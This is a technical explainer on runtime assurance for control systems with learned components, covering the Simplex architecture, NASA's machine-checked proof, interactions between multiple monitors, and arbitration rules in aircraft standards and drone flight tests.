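# Verifying the composition of runtime monitors and control loops around learned components

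## Monitors, recovery loops and the assumption that they can be analysed separately

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a machine safe while it operates. Software simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly observes a part that they cannot check thoroughly and overrides it when necessary. The untrusted part may be a human pilot, a complicated control program or a learned component, meaning a part, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than a written design.

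Real machines often carry several such safeguards. An aircraft may have one to avoid hitting the ground, one to avoid hitting other aircraft and one to stay inside its permitted airspace, all acting on the same control surfaces. Control theory supports the habit of arguing for the safety of each one separately, but only under certain conditions, which have to be checked.

### A small aircraft flown by a network

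In a small uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, sensors measure height, speed and attitude many times a second, the network computes a command for the control surfaces and throttle, and the aircraft responds. This repeating cycle is a control loop. A runtime monitor is software that checks the aircraft's state against a condition and raises a signal when the aircraft breaks the condition or is about to. A switch then replaces the network's command to the control surfaces with one from a recovery function, also called a fallback. In this example, the recovery function is a fixed manoeuvre that levels the wings and pulls the nose up. The combination of an untrusted controller (the network), a trusted controller (the recovery function) and a switch between them is called the Simplex architecture. It is the basic form of runtime assurance, and NASA has a machine-checked proof for it.

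The example is invented, but fighter aircraft have carried a similar system since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved a student pilot in May 2016. The student had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the system rolled the diving aircraft level and pulled it up. The untrusted controller in that case was a person, but the safety argument rests on the monitor and the recovery, so it would be the same if a neural network replaced the pilot, or if that network were later retrained. This is an example of separation, which means that the safety argument for one part stays valid whatever another part does.

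Some designs use a safety filter or a shield instead of a switch. A safety filter makes the smallest change to the proposed command that keeps the aircraft in a safe set of states. A shield removes unsafe actions from the discrete choices available to a learning agent. Designers also stack these devices. Hobbs and colleagues show a drone with four layers of control (stabilisation, guidance, route and mission planning), each with its own monitor and backup. Where several monitors can trigger different recoveries at once, the system needs an arbitration rule to determine which command the aircraft carries out.

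The ground monitor should check whether the aircraft still has enough height to pull up, because an aircraft can be in the air and already unable to avoid a crash. Let h be the height, v the speed of descent and a the greatest upward acceleration that the pull-up can produce. Stopping the descent takes v²/(2a) of height, so in this simplified vertical model the aircraft can still escape exactly when v² ≤ 2ah. With a = 5 metres per second squared and a height of 40 metres, the highest recoverable descent speed is 20 metres per second. At 25 metres per second the pull-up needs 62.5 metres, so no controller can prevent the crash.

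The states that satisfy the inequality form a controlled invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some allowed control action keeps the system inside it. Formally, let F(x, u) be the state that follows state x under action u, and let U be the set of actions the system can perform. A set S is controlled invariant if for every x in S there is a u in U such that F(x, u) is also in S. For the aircraft, pulling up is such an action because 2ah − v² stays constant until the descent stops, so it cannot turn negative before then. The monitor must trigger the recovery before the aircraft leaves the set, with some margin for delay and measurement error.

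### How engineers justified taking loops one at a time

*Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, describes how early process control used one sensor, one actuator and one controller for each of a few important variables. More loops were added later, and a plant can now have thousands. *Interaction*, a chapter in Åström and Hägglund's 2006 textbook on industrial controllers, explains that engineers can often still deal with them one at a time because the loops barely affect one another. Where loops do affect one another, analysing them separately needs a justification.

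The oldest one is a difference in speed. In the small aircraft, a fast inner loop holds the pitch angle while a slow outer loop steers towards a waypoint by sending the inner loop a series of target angles. If the inner loop settles quickly enough, the outer loop's designer can assume that the aircraft simply takes the requested angle. *Control Paradigms*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the rule of thumb that the inner loop should be at least five times faster than the outer one. Engineers tune the inner loop first, with the outer loop switched off, and then tune the outer loop with the inner one running. In the chapter's worked example, an inner controller with a gain of 5 makes its part of the process respond six times as fast as before.

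The small-gain theorem gives a more general condition for any two parts that feed each other. Two parts that are each stable can be unstable together, as Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Input–Output Stability*, because a disturbance can grow each time it goes round the loop. The theorem rules this out if the product of the parts' gains is below 1, where a part's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. With gains of 0.5 and 1.5, a disturbance has at most 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its original size after one trip round the loop and 0.5625 after two, and the disturbance and all its echoes add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 times the original. With gains of 0.5 and 2.5, the product is 1.25 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The loop may still be stable, because the theorem is based only on the size of signals, not on whether the returning signal cancels the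 disturbance or adds to it.

The speed rule is closely related to the small-gain condition. Teel and colleagues analyse a controller whose commands pass through a fast actuator with a response time proportional to a small number ε. The actuator's lag enters the loop with a gain of εγ₂ and the rest of the loop has a gain of γ₁, so the small-gain condition holds whenever ε is below 1/(γ₁γ₂). A sufficiently fast inner loop can be safely ignored because the gain around the loop is too small for its errors to build up.

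Computer scientists arrived at a third justification, the contract. A contract is a pair (A, G) in which the component guarantees property G as long as its surroundings satisfy assumption A. *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) defines this over time. For every possible behaviour of the component and every time t, if the inputs have satisfied A up to t, then the state and the outputs have satisfied G up to t. For example, the pitch loop might guarantee an error below two degrees, assuming that the requested angle never changes by more than ten degrees a second. The guidance loop must then guarantee that limit on its requests. Once every component's assumptions follow from its neighbours' guarantees, the engineer has a result about the whole aircraft without modelling it in one piece, and can replace any component with another that meets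 the same contract.

However, guidance also relies on the pitch loop, so the argument is circular. Saoud and colleagues prove that ordinary contracts suffice when the connections contain no cycle, and give a counterexample for when they do. A component starts at x = 0 and grows at the rate √w, where w is its input. It satisfies the contract "if the input stays at zero, the output stays at zero". If its output x is connected to its own input, the equation becomes dx/dt = √x, which has the solution x = t²/4, so the output can move away from zero with no outside cause. The circular argument becomes valid if at least one component in each cycle has a guarantee that outlasts its assumption by some short time. A delay or a sampled output can provide this. For contracts that only confine variables to fixed sets, the ordinary version is enough if the equations are suitably smooth, which the square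 root is not at zero.

The small-gain condition can also be derived from contracts. Suppose a component guarantees an output of at most γa + β whenever its input is at most a. Its output can be fed back as input without violating that assumption if γa + β ≤ a, which means a must be at least β/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.75 this minimum is 4β, the same factor of four as before. *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* extends the idea from staying near an operating point to properties such as "congestion on these two joined stretches of freeway keeps clearing". Contracts are also directly linked to controlled invariant sets. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) defines a component as satisfying its contract if some feedback controller keeps its state and output in the promised sets for every input the assumption allows.

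The contracts still have to be found, and *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) presents an algorithm for finding them for interconnected systems, including a small direct-current power grid. It leaves the design of controllers that would meet the contracts to future work.

### Four ways for loops to interact badly

Monitors or loops conflict, in the strict sense, when each is correct alone but they cannot all meet their requirements together. Some of the problems below are conflicts in this sense, and the rest come from loops that could have coexisted if their designers had accounted for the others.

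The clearest case is when two monitors issue contradictory commands. Suppose the small aircraft is diving towards the ground close to a geofence, the border of its permitted airspace. The ground recovery needs level wings, but the fence recovery needs a bank, which turns part of the lift sideways and leaves less of it to stop the descent. Hobbs and colleagues discuss the same two dangers and note that a system which deals with the ground first may cross the fence. Each monitor can have a controlled invariant set while the overlap of the two sets is not controlled invariant, because from some states in the overlap every action that respects one boundary breaks the other.

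Loops can also interfere through the shared physical state, even when their commands do not contradict each other. *Interaction* gives an example of two controllers, each with its own input and measurement, on a process where each input affects both measurements. The first loop behaves well alone. When the second runs with gain k, the steady effect of the first controller's input on its own measurement is multiplied by (1 − k)/(1 + k). This factor is 1 when k is 0, zero when k is 1, and negative when k is greater than 1. When it is negative, the first controller pushes its measurement the wrong way, although the controller itself has not changed. The same chapter describes two motors that turn one shaft, each with a controller that accumulates past error. After a brief measurement fault in one controller, its motor ends up braking against the other.

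Repeated switching can occur with only one monitor. The network descends, the monitor hands over to the recovery, the aircraft climbs just inside the safe set, and the network regains control and descends again. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and list worn actuators and interrupted on-board equipment among its harmful effects. Designers often latch the recovery, so that it keeps control until a separate release condition holds. The F-16 system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. However, when there are several loops, latching one locks the others out for longer.

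One loop can disable or misinform another by locking it out. Suppose the outer guidance loop accumulates past error, as many controllers do, and the recovery loop takes over the elevator. Guidance commands then have no effect, so the error keeps accumulating and produces a violent command when control returns, a problem called windup. *Control Paradigms* warns that the outer loop's feedback is broken whenever the inner loop reaches its limits or an operator switches it to manual, and that anyone who builds the pair from two independent controllers has to solve the problem by hand.

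Hobbs and colleagues observe that a ground-avoidance system with a failed navigation sensor could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The F-16 system therefore does not start a recovery while a subsystem it relies on has failed. This is sensible, but it means a false alarm from a failure monitor can switch off ground-collision protection.

### Why properties that must always hold compose poorly

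*Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) explains why analysing components separately works for most engineering but not for safety. It distinguishes properties that should hold most of the time from those that must hold all the time. For the first kind, such as a laptop not freezing, reasoning from the parts to the whole works well enough. Safety is of the second kind, and when such a property fails, investigators generally find an interaction among components that nobody had expected. Separate analyses can miss that interaction even when each is correct. According to Rushby, this is why regulators examine complete systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes and engines, because a component's behaviour depends on the particular aircraft around it.

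Rushby divides unexpected interactions into those along unknown pathways and those that involve unexpected behaviour along known ones. Avionics engineers guard against unknown pathways with partitioning, which makes programs on a shared computer run as though each had its own machine. Partitioning works for memory, processor time and network traffic, but it cannot do much for two loops that steer the same aircraft, because the airframe connects them.

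Engineers can use monitors and proof to guard against unexpected behaviour on known pathways. According to Rushby, monitors reduce the frequency or severity of failures, typically by turning a malfunction into a loss of function, but do not eliminate failures. Proof uses contracts in which component A guarantees p assuming q, and component B guarantees q assuming p. The teams that build A and B may never have heard of each other, so in practice it takes luck for their assumptions and guarantees to fit.

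Even a very simple monitor can depend on assumptions that its designers have not noticed. Rushby examines a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and a checker shuts them down if the results differ. One obvious weakness is that both processors might fail in the same way, but an automated search for counterexamples found others. In one, both processors are healthy, but the part that distributes the input sends them different wrong values that happen to give the same result, so the checker passes on a wrong answer. This flaw is easy to remove by having each processor send the checker its input as well as its output.

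Anyone who puts several monitors around a learned component must therefore answer three questions. The first is how the loops affect one another, whether through commands, the physical state or shared information. The second is which of the resulting conflicts a proof can exclude, which it can only bound, and under what assumptions. The third is what the learned component changes. A neural network comes without a specification of what it guarantees, so it is hard to write a contract for it. Engineers may have to use closed-loop verification instead, proving a property of the controller, the sensors and the physical system running together.

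## One monitor and one fallback: NASA's machine-checked proof

The Simplex architecture is the easiest case to analyse because it has only one monitor, so there is no other monitor for it to conflict with. The premises of NASA's machine-checked theorem about Simplex show what an engineer must know about a system that contains a neural network and what can remain unknown.

### From software upgrades to neural networks

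The architecture began as a way to replace control software in a plant that had to keep running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard semiconductor-manufacturing process. Lui Sha's *Dependable system upgrade* (1998) bases such upgrades on "analytically redundant" controllers, which differ in design but can each keep the plant within its requirements.

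Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, while its secondary controller uses the much older and better understood control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. A neural network can replace the complex controller, just as it could replace the F-16 pilot.

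### The theorem and its proof

In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024), Slagel, White and colleagues wrote the architecture as a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary instructions with differential equations so that it can describe both the software and the physical motion the software controls. They proved their theorem in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a theorem prover in which a person directs the proof and the computer checks each step. An extension called Plaidypvs supplies the rules for reasoning about hybrid programs.

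In slightly simplified notation, the whole system is one line:

((?M ; network, with M checked at least every τ seconds) ∪ (?¬M ; fallback))*

M is the condition the monitor checks, and ?M means "go on only if M is true". The sign ∪ means a choice between two branches, and the star means that the whole expression repeats any number of times. The network controls the machine while M holds, and the fallback takes over once a check shows that M has failed.

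Let S be the safety property, for example that a car stays at least a distance D from a wall. Let G be a condition, chosen by the engineer, that describes states from which the fallback can take over. The theorem says that S holds after every possible run of the program if the engineer can prove three things:

- At the start, S is true, and so is either M or G.
- From a safe state, every monitored run of the network's branch ends in a state where S is true and either M or G is true.
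- From any state where G is true, the fallback keeps S true however many times it runs.

The proof is by induction on the rounds of the loop. We call a state covered if it is safe and either M holds or the fallback could run from there indefinitely without violating S. The machine starts in a covered state. If M holds, the network's branch runs and ends in a safe state where M or G holds, so that state is also covered. If M does not hold, the fallback runs, keeps S true, and could continue safely from wherever it stops. Every round therefore ends in a covered state, which is safe by definition.

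The paper's example is a vehicle that accelerates towards a wall. The untrusted controller chooses the acceleration, and the model does not specify how. The proof relies only on the acceleration being positive and never exceeding a constant A. The fallback brakes at the same rate A.

A short calculation gives the margin such a monitor needs. If the vehicle has speed v at one check, then in the worst case it accelerates at A until the next check, τ seconds later. It covers vτ + Aτ²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + Aτ. Braking at the same rate A takes another (v + Aτ)²/(2A) metres. M must require that the distance left before the safety limit is at least the sum of these two distances. With A = 5 metres per second squared and v = 10 metres per second, braking alone takes 10 metres. The vehicle needs 14.2 metres if the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds and 35 metres if it checks once a second.

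This is also why the proof needs no assumptions about the network. The calculation covers every acceleration the network could choose, up to the limit A, and full throttle is the worst case. The engine determines A, and the network cannot change it. The proof therefore establishes for this system the same separation described earlier for the F-16 system.

The theorem does not guarantee that the vehicle will make any progress. A poor network may trigger the fallback constantly, and the basic model allows the fallback to keep control forever. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues) therefore adds a rule requiring M to be true whenever the fallback releases control. Another rule proves that some run of the program regains M after losing it, but not that every run does.

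That follow-up paper has three examples of the rules applied to drones. In one, a drone meets an oncoming aircraft in a narrow corridor and has to move sideways by D metres. With sideways acceleration A this takes √(2D/A) seconds, during which the two aircraft may approach each other at twice the maximum speed V. The drone must start the manoeuvre while the gap is more than D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)), where τ is the time between checks. For D = 50 metres, A = 4 metres per second squared, V = 15 metres per second and τ = 0.5 seconds, that is 215 metres. In another, a drone flies inside a circular airspace with a warning zone around the edge. The zone has to be as wide as the distance the drone can fly between two checks plus twice its largest turning radius.

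In both papers, attempting the proof revealed limits on τ that the designers did not start with. For example, when one drone follows another, τ must be at most the difference between the follower's highest and lowest speeds, divided by its braking rate.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem applies to a real machine only if three premises hold. The fallback has to keep the system safe starting from any state in which the switch may engage it. The monitor has to switch early enough to allow for the delay between its checks. And the state the monitor measures has to be the true state.

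The proof obligations explicitly cover the fallback and the delay, but the assumption that measurements are accurate is only implicit. The model has no separate variable for what the sensors report, so the test ?M in the hybrid program uses the vehicle's actual position and speed.

This premise fails if sensing is itself learned. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the wall from camera images and overestimates it by 5 metres. In the braking example with a check every 0.2 seconds, M stays true until the vehicle is 14.2 − 5 = 9.2 metres from the limit. The vehicle needs 10 metres to brake, so it crosses the limit even if the fallback reacts at once. The fallback is still correct and the checks are still frequent enough. If the engineer knew that the error never exceeded 5 metres, adding 5 metres to the margin would repair the argument. But the engineer would have to show that the network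 stays within that bound for every image the camera might record, and the theorem was attractive because it avoided having to prove such things about a network.

Learned parts were already used inside the switch in the 1990s. Ferreira and Krogh (1998), in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, used neural networks to help choose which controller should act in each control period, and tested the method on controlling the level of a submerged vessel. They gave sufficient conditions for the resulting system to be stable, so the argument in this case depends on properties of the networks.

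The model of the physical machine must also be right. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system responds, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. A worn brake that delivers 3 metres per second squared instead of 5 would invalidate every distance calculated above.

Finally, the network must not be able to affect the monitor except by moving the machine. The hybrid program guarantees this by construction, but a real network may share a chip with the monitor and could delay or crash it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) partitions the chip with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems. The network runs under Linux in one partition, and the sensors, actuators, monitor and fallback run in the other. If the network's output arrives too late,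 the monitor can treat the delay as a fault and switch to the fallback. Messages between the partitions take time, which the designer has to include in the control loop's delay.

### Retraining the network while the fallback drives

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the monitor's decisions as training data. While the fallback controls the machine, the network continues to output actions, but the machine does not execute them. A simulator predicts the effect of each action, and the training algorithm penalises those from which the fallback could not have recovered. Control returns to the network once the machine is well away from the switching boundary, or once a simulation predicts no new switch in the near future.

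In one test, a simulated rover drove among obstacles from 10,000 random starting points, and the fallback stepped in during 456 runs. The test produced about 71,000 training updates. On 1,000 further runs without the fallback, the original network proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 and reached the target in 865. After retraining, the figures were 8 and 970. In another test, a deliberately undertrained network controlled insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The premise about the fallback is demanding in this example, because the fallback can only switch off the pump and cannot take back insulin already given. The monitor therefore has to act before the excessive dose.

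The trusted half passes information to the network here, but the original argument is unaffected because the theorem covers every behaviour of the network, including behaviour that changes over time, as long as the monitor keeps checking. Phan and colleagues compared their method, which penalises the network for unrecoverable actions, with one that silently replaces each such action and trains the network on the replacement. With an inverted pendulum, networks that learned from replacements produced unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that learned from penalties produced none. A monitor that corrects every mistake can thus prevent the learning loop from registering any. Penalties are only as good as the monitor's condition, because the network receives no penalty for a danger that the monitor misses.

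### Fallbacks without a proof

Proving in advance that a fallback is safe is often the hardest part, particularly when the equations of motion are nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof. At each step, an untrusted main controller proposes one command, and a second untrusted controller extends it into a complete plan. A trusted decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system would stay safe indefinitely, for example because the plan ends with a car parked at the roadside. If the module rejects the plan or can't finish checking it in time, the system continues with the last plan that passed.

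The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan. After each step, the rest of that plan is still safe, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. So neither controller can make the system unsafe. The module checks that one particular plan works from the current state, so the proof need not assume that the fallback works from every state in which it may take over.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. An ordinary autopilot steered each aircraft towards its destination, and neural networks planned the avoidance manoeuvres. The networks were compressed versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed mainly for two aircraft at a time, so each aircraft ran a separate copy for every other aircraft and used the output for the nearest one. With three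 aircraft and the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With the decision module and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the minimum separation was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone were again unsafe, while the protected group formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

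The module predicted flight using the same model that simulated the aircraft, so these results do not show how well it works when an aircraft behaves differently from the model. In a separate test with seven ground robots, the module allowed for bounded sensor errors by calculating every position the robots might reach, which took about 1.5 milliseconds. Computing speed is a more serious constraint for the aircraft. The flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the controllers chose a new strategy every two seconds. At that rate, a single processor could simulate fifteen aircraft only about seven seconds ahead between decisions.

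In this design, the main controller can make only one proposal per step. A later section covers the other problems that arise when a network can keep submitting proposals until one passes.

### Trusted software that uses a network's output

An earlier design, Perception Simplex, gives the monitor its own sensing, which is not learned. A neural network detects obstacles for a car, and a conventional geometric algorithm looks for them separately in data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The algorithm is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle, the part of the system that is not learned stops the car. But the algorithm has no information about lanes, so the car may also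 stop for a harmless object in the next lane.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two halves exchange more information. In one direction, the trusted half sends the learned planner the position of the missed obstacle and requests a new plan. It then checks the new plan and brakes if that plan is also unsafe. The original argument still holds because the learned planner's plan has to pass the same check.

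In the other direction, the trusted half uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are to decide whether an obstacle matters. Safety standards normally prohibit this kind of dependence. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection is correct and neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds into the other. They also prove that the trusted half must not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, such as a shared preprocessing stage, because one fault there could disable both detectors.

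Synergistic Simplex is at a disadvantage to Perception Simplex when both learned functions fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault alone causes unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle causes unsafe driving when there is no monitor, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault spreads to the trusted half. With both faults present, the probability of unsafe driving is f₁ under Perception Simplex, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ under Synergistic Simplex, and f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor. For the invented values f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4, these probabilities are 0.20, 0.36 and 0.60.

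Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes, so the guarantee never covered a double failure. They are right about the formal guarantee, but that doesn't settle how often both functions fail together. Their definition of independence allows the two functions to share an input. In their experiments, a single driving network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so an unusual scene might well cause both to fail.

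The experiments assumed correct lanes, working sensors and stationary obstacles. When the network missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected car crashed in all ten runs, and neither protected version crashed in any. When the obstacle was in the next lane, Perception Simplex finished the route in one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven. In a different simulator, asking the planner for a new plan let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

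### Several fallbacks behind one monitor

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives a single decision module several fallbacks to choose from. The paper's wheeled robot has to stay within 1 metre of a path. It has two fallbacks, and the slower one can recover from more situations than the faster one. Before the robot drives, software calculates the positions and headings from which each fallback can recover on paths of different curvature. This takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop.

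While the robot drives, the module predicts the result of each command from the main controller and allows it if at least one fallback could recover from there. If none could, the last fallback that qualified takes over. The module may later switch to a faster fallback, but never back to a slower one, so the number of switches in one recovery is limited. In 81,749 control cycles on the real robot, these decisions took 0.0281 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 milliseconds available. The worst case is measured rather than proven, and Jäger and colleagues say the gap needs further analysis.

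In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation, predicting one step ahead kept the robot within 1 metre of the path in all 4,000 runs, despite a fault that reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. On the real robot, one-step prediction failed with every choice of fallbacks, and in one test the robot strayed more than 11 metres from the path. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and delays in the motors. Jäger and colleagues compensated by predicting more steps ahead, but they found the necessary number by trial, so the proof does not cover it.

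With predictions ten steps ahead, the robot never broke the limit with either fallback alone, in a total of 86 interventions. With both available, it broke the limit three times in 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. Jäger and colleagues trace these violations to switches to the faster fallback during a recovery. Predicting fifteen steps ahead removed them. With twelve steps, the robot also completed three runs on an urban track while driven by a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and strayed at most 41 centimetres from the path.

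A single decision module switches between these fallbacks, so only one runs at a time. When several monitors run at the same time, each with its own fallback, a proof also has to cover their concurrent behavior. Slagel and colleagues leave systems made of several Simplex units to future work, because their framework would first need a way to model concurrent programs.

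## Aircraft with several monitors: fixed priorities and relaxed requirements

When several monitors on an aircraft request different recoveries at once, most arbitration rules rank the requests in a fixed order and apply only the first. Such a rule is simple to program and check, but it can pick a manoeuvre that worsens a danger another monitor has detected.

### NASA's competing monitors

NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) grew out of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. By 2017, engineers at the Armstrong Flight Research Center had adapted that system to small drones and added a waypoint follower, a geofence and a forced-landing function. All four functions had to share one autopilot.

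*Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, by Hook and Skoog, describes an aircraft with several monitors, each of which checks for one kind of danger. The ground monitor, for example, predicts escape trajectories, compares them with the terrain and calculates how long the aircraft can wait before it must evade. When a monitor detects that the aircraft has to act, it sends a request that names a manoeuvre and the consequence of the danger. A component called the "moral compass" selects the request with the highest consequence, and a coupler translates the chosen manoeuvre into commands for the existing autopilot. If no monitor sends a request, the aircraft continues its mission.

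The ranking depends on who could get hurt. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* lists loss of life as the consequence of hitting another aircraft and loss of property as the consequence of hitting the ground. Flying too close to other traffic without a risk of collision only breaks a rule of behaviour. An uncrewed aircraft that cannot avoid both a hill and a passenger plane should therefore hit the hill. The same order would make less sense in an F-16, where hitting the ground also kills the pilot.

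Hook and Skoog considered a single "mother of all" monitor but decided against it because they expected several simple systems to be more robust and easier to verify than one complex system. For example, if there were four kinds of danger and each could occur in ten different ways, engineers could test four separate monitors with 40 cases, while a combined monitor would have 10,000 combinations to get right. Those combinations can still occur in flight, and with separate monitors the selection rule has to handle them. That rule is much simpler than a combined monitor would be and takes much less into account.

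Suppose the traffic monitor requests a descent while the ground monitor requests a climb. The selection rule picks the descent because a collision with traffic has the higher consequence. A level turn might have avoided both dangers, but neither monitor requested one. Skoog's diagram of EVAA's second phase adds an input for "non-viable maneuvers by consequence". This would presumably let monitors rule out manoeuvres as well as request them, so the selection rule could reject a descent into the ground.

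The first flight tests, which began in May 2017, deliberately used monitors that were not integrated with each other. In one demonstration, the drone's route led it towards a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle, and control passed between the waypoint follower, the geofence monitor and the ground monitor. The demonstration shows that the selection worked for one arrangement of hazards, but not how often it would go wrong in others.

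EVAA also has a second switch for when the system's own data or equipment become unreliable. Hook and Skoog wanted the safety monitors to be able to keep working in such an emergency, whereas the F-16 system withholds its recovery.

### What the industry standard requires

ASTM International published its first standard for runtime assurance on aircraft, F3269, in 2017. According to Hook and Skoog, the working group behind it formed to capture the EVAA concept. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers untrusted functions of any kind, including machine learning, and has requirements for systems with several monitors.

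Its coverage rule determines where the untrusted function may operate. Let Mⱼ be the set of operating points where monitor j can detect misbehaviour, and let Rᵢ be the set of points where recovery function i can keep the aircraft safe. The system covers the points in

(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

which means that every operating point needs at least one monitor and at least one recovery function. The designer must keep the system inside this region, either by adding monitors and recoveries to fill any gaps or by prohibiting operation there.

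On its own, the formula would accept a point covered by a geofence monitor and a ground recovery, even if that recovery is no use for what the monitor detects. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, give a stricter condition. Each point must have a monitor that can detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery function.

A harder problem arises when two dangers occur together. In the earlier example of an aircraft diving close to a geofence, pulling up may carry it over the fence. If Rᵢ describes only safety from the ground, this point counts as covered. The standard defines Rᵢ by the safety of the whole aircraft, so the point should count only if some recovery deals with both dangers. This is the right definition, but it means the engineer working on the ground recovery also has to know about the fence. The coverage rule can exclude a conflict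 between the two recoveries only if the engineers analyse them together.

The standard requires the safety monitor to select exactly one source of commands at any time. If the monitor contains several monitoring functions, it must have an arbitrator to choose between their recommendations, and if several recovery functions are available, it must have a priority scheme. The standard's only guidance on setting priorities is that the scheme could choose the recovery with the lowest-risk outcome. Nagarajan and colleagues confirm that the designer must provide clear priority logic but is free to decide what it is. A system with a bad order of priority can therefore meet these requirements as long as the order is unambiguous.

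ASTM also allows several complete runtime assurance systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete to produce the same output. A ground system and a fence system that both command the same autopilot fail this condition, so the designer has to put them under a common arbitrator. ASTM only recommends avoiding frequent switching back and forth, but it requires the designer to prevent harmful transients when a switch occurs.

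Nagarajan and colleagues, who include US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing staff, conclude by calling for more detailed research on arbitration between multiple monitors and recovery functions.

### 115 drone flights at NASA Langley

A different NASA group, at the Langley Research Center, tested a fixed priority table in flight. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues report 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022 in which the system only logged the actions it would have taken. In another 54 flights, up to October 2023, it sent its commands to the autopilot.

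The untrusted component was a commercial autopilot, not a neural network. The campaign therefore provides evidence about arbitration between monitors, but little about what changes when a component is learned.

The aircraft was a drone with eight rotors. It flew over an empty test range, and the engineers added virtual buildings and crowds to the software's map. The monitors could request three actions, which the system ranked by urgency:

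| Danger | When the monitor reacts | Action | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation failure | Too few satellites or too much position error | Land at once | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land at once | 1 |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Signal below a set level | Fly to an assigned site and land | 2 |
| Nearby obstacle | Distance below 50 feet | Hover | 3 |
| Possible loss of control | Depends on likelihood and on people below | None, assigned site or land at once | – , 2 or 1 |

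The last row takes more calculation than the others. The software uses the wind and the health of the autopilot and motors to estimate how likely the drone is to go out of control. It then predicts where the drone would fall and estimates the probability of a casualty there from the population density, the shelter and the energy of the impact. A second table gives the action for each combination of the two estimates. A separate geofence monitor orders an immediate landing if the drone would cross the boundary after a total loss of power.

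Before a command reaches the autopilot, another monitor checks that the autopilot can execute it. The Langley team built this monitor with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. The monitor permits an immediate landing from any state, but it permits hovering only if navigation and velocity data are healthy, and a flight to an assigned site only if the landing coordinates are valid too. To resume the planned route, the drone also needs the pilot's permission. The monitor never had to refuse a command in flight, because the selection software produced only valid ones. It checks whether a command is possible in the current state, but not whether another command would be safer.

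Ancel and colleagues describe in detail two of the flights in which commands were executed. During these flights, the system had to choose between simultaneous dangers three times. It chose the assigned landing site over hovering twice and an immediate landing over hovering once, as the table specified. Soon after each change of mode, the pilot took over and steered the drone past the hazard so that the test could continue. The experiment was not meant to evaluate how the autopilot performed after the change, so it does not show that the drone would have ended up safe.

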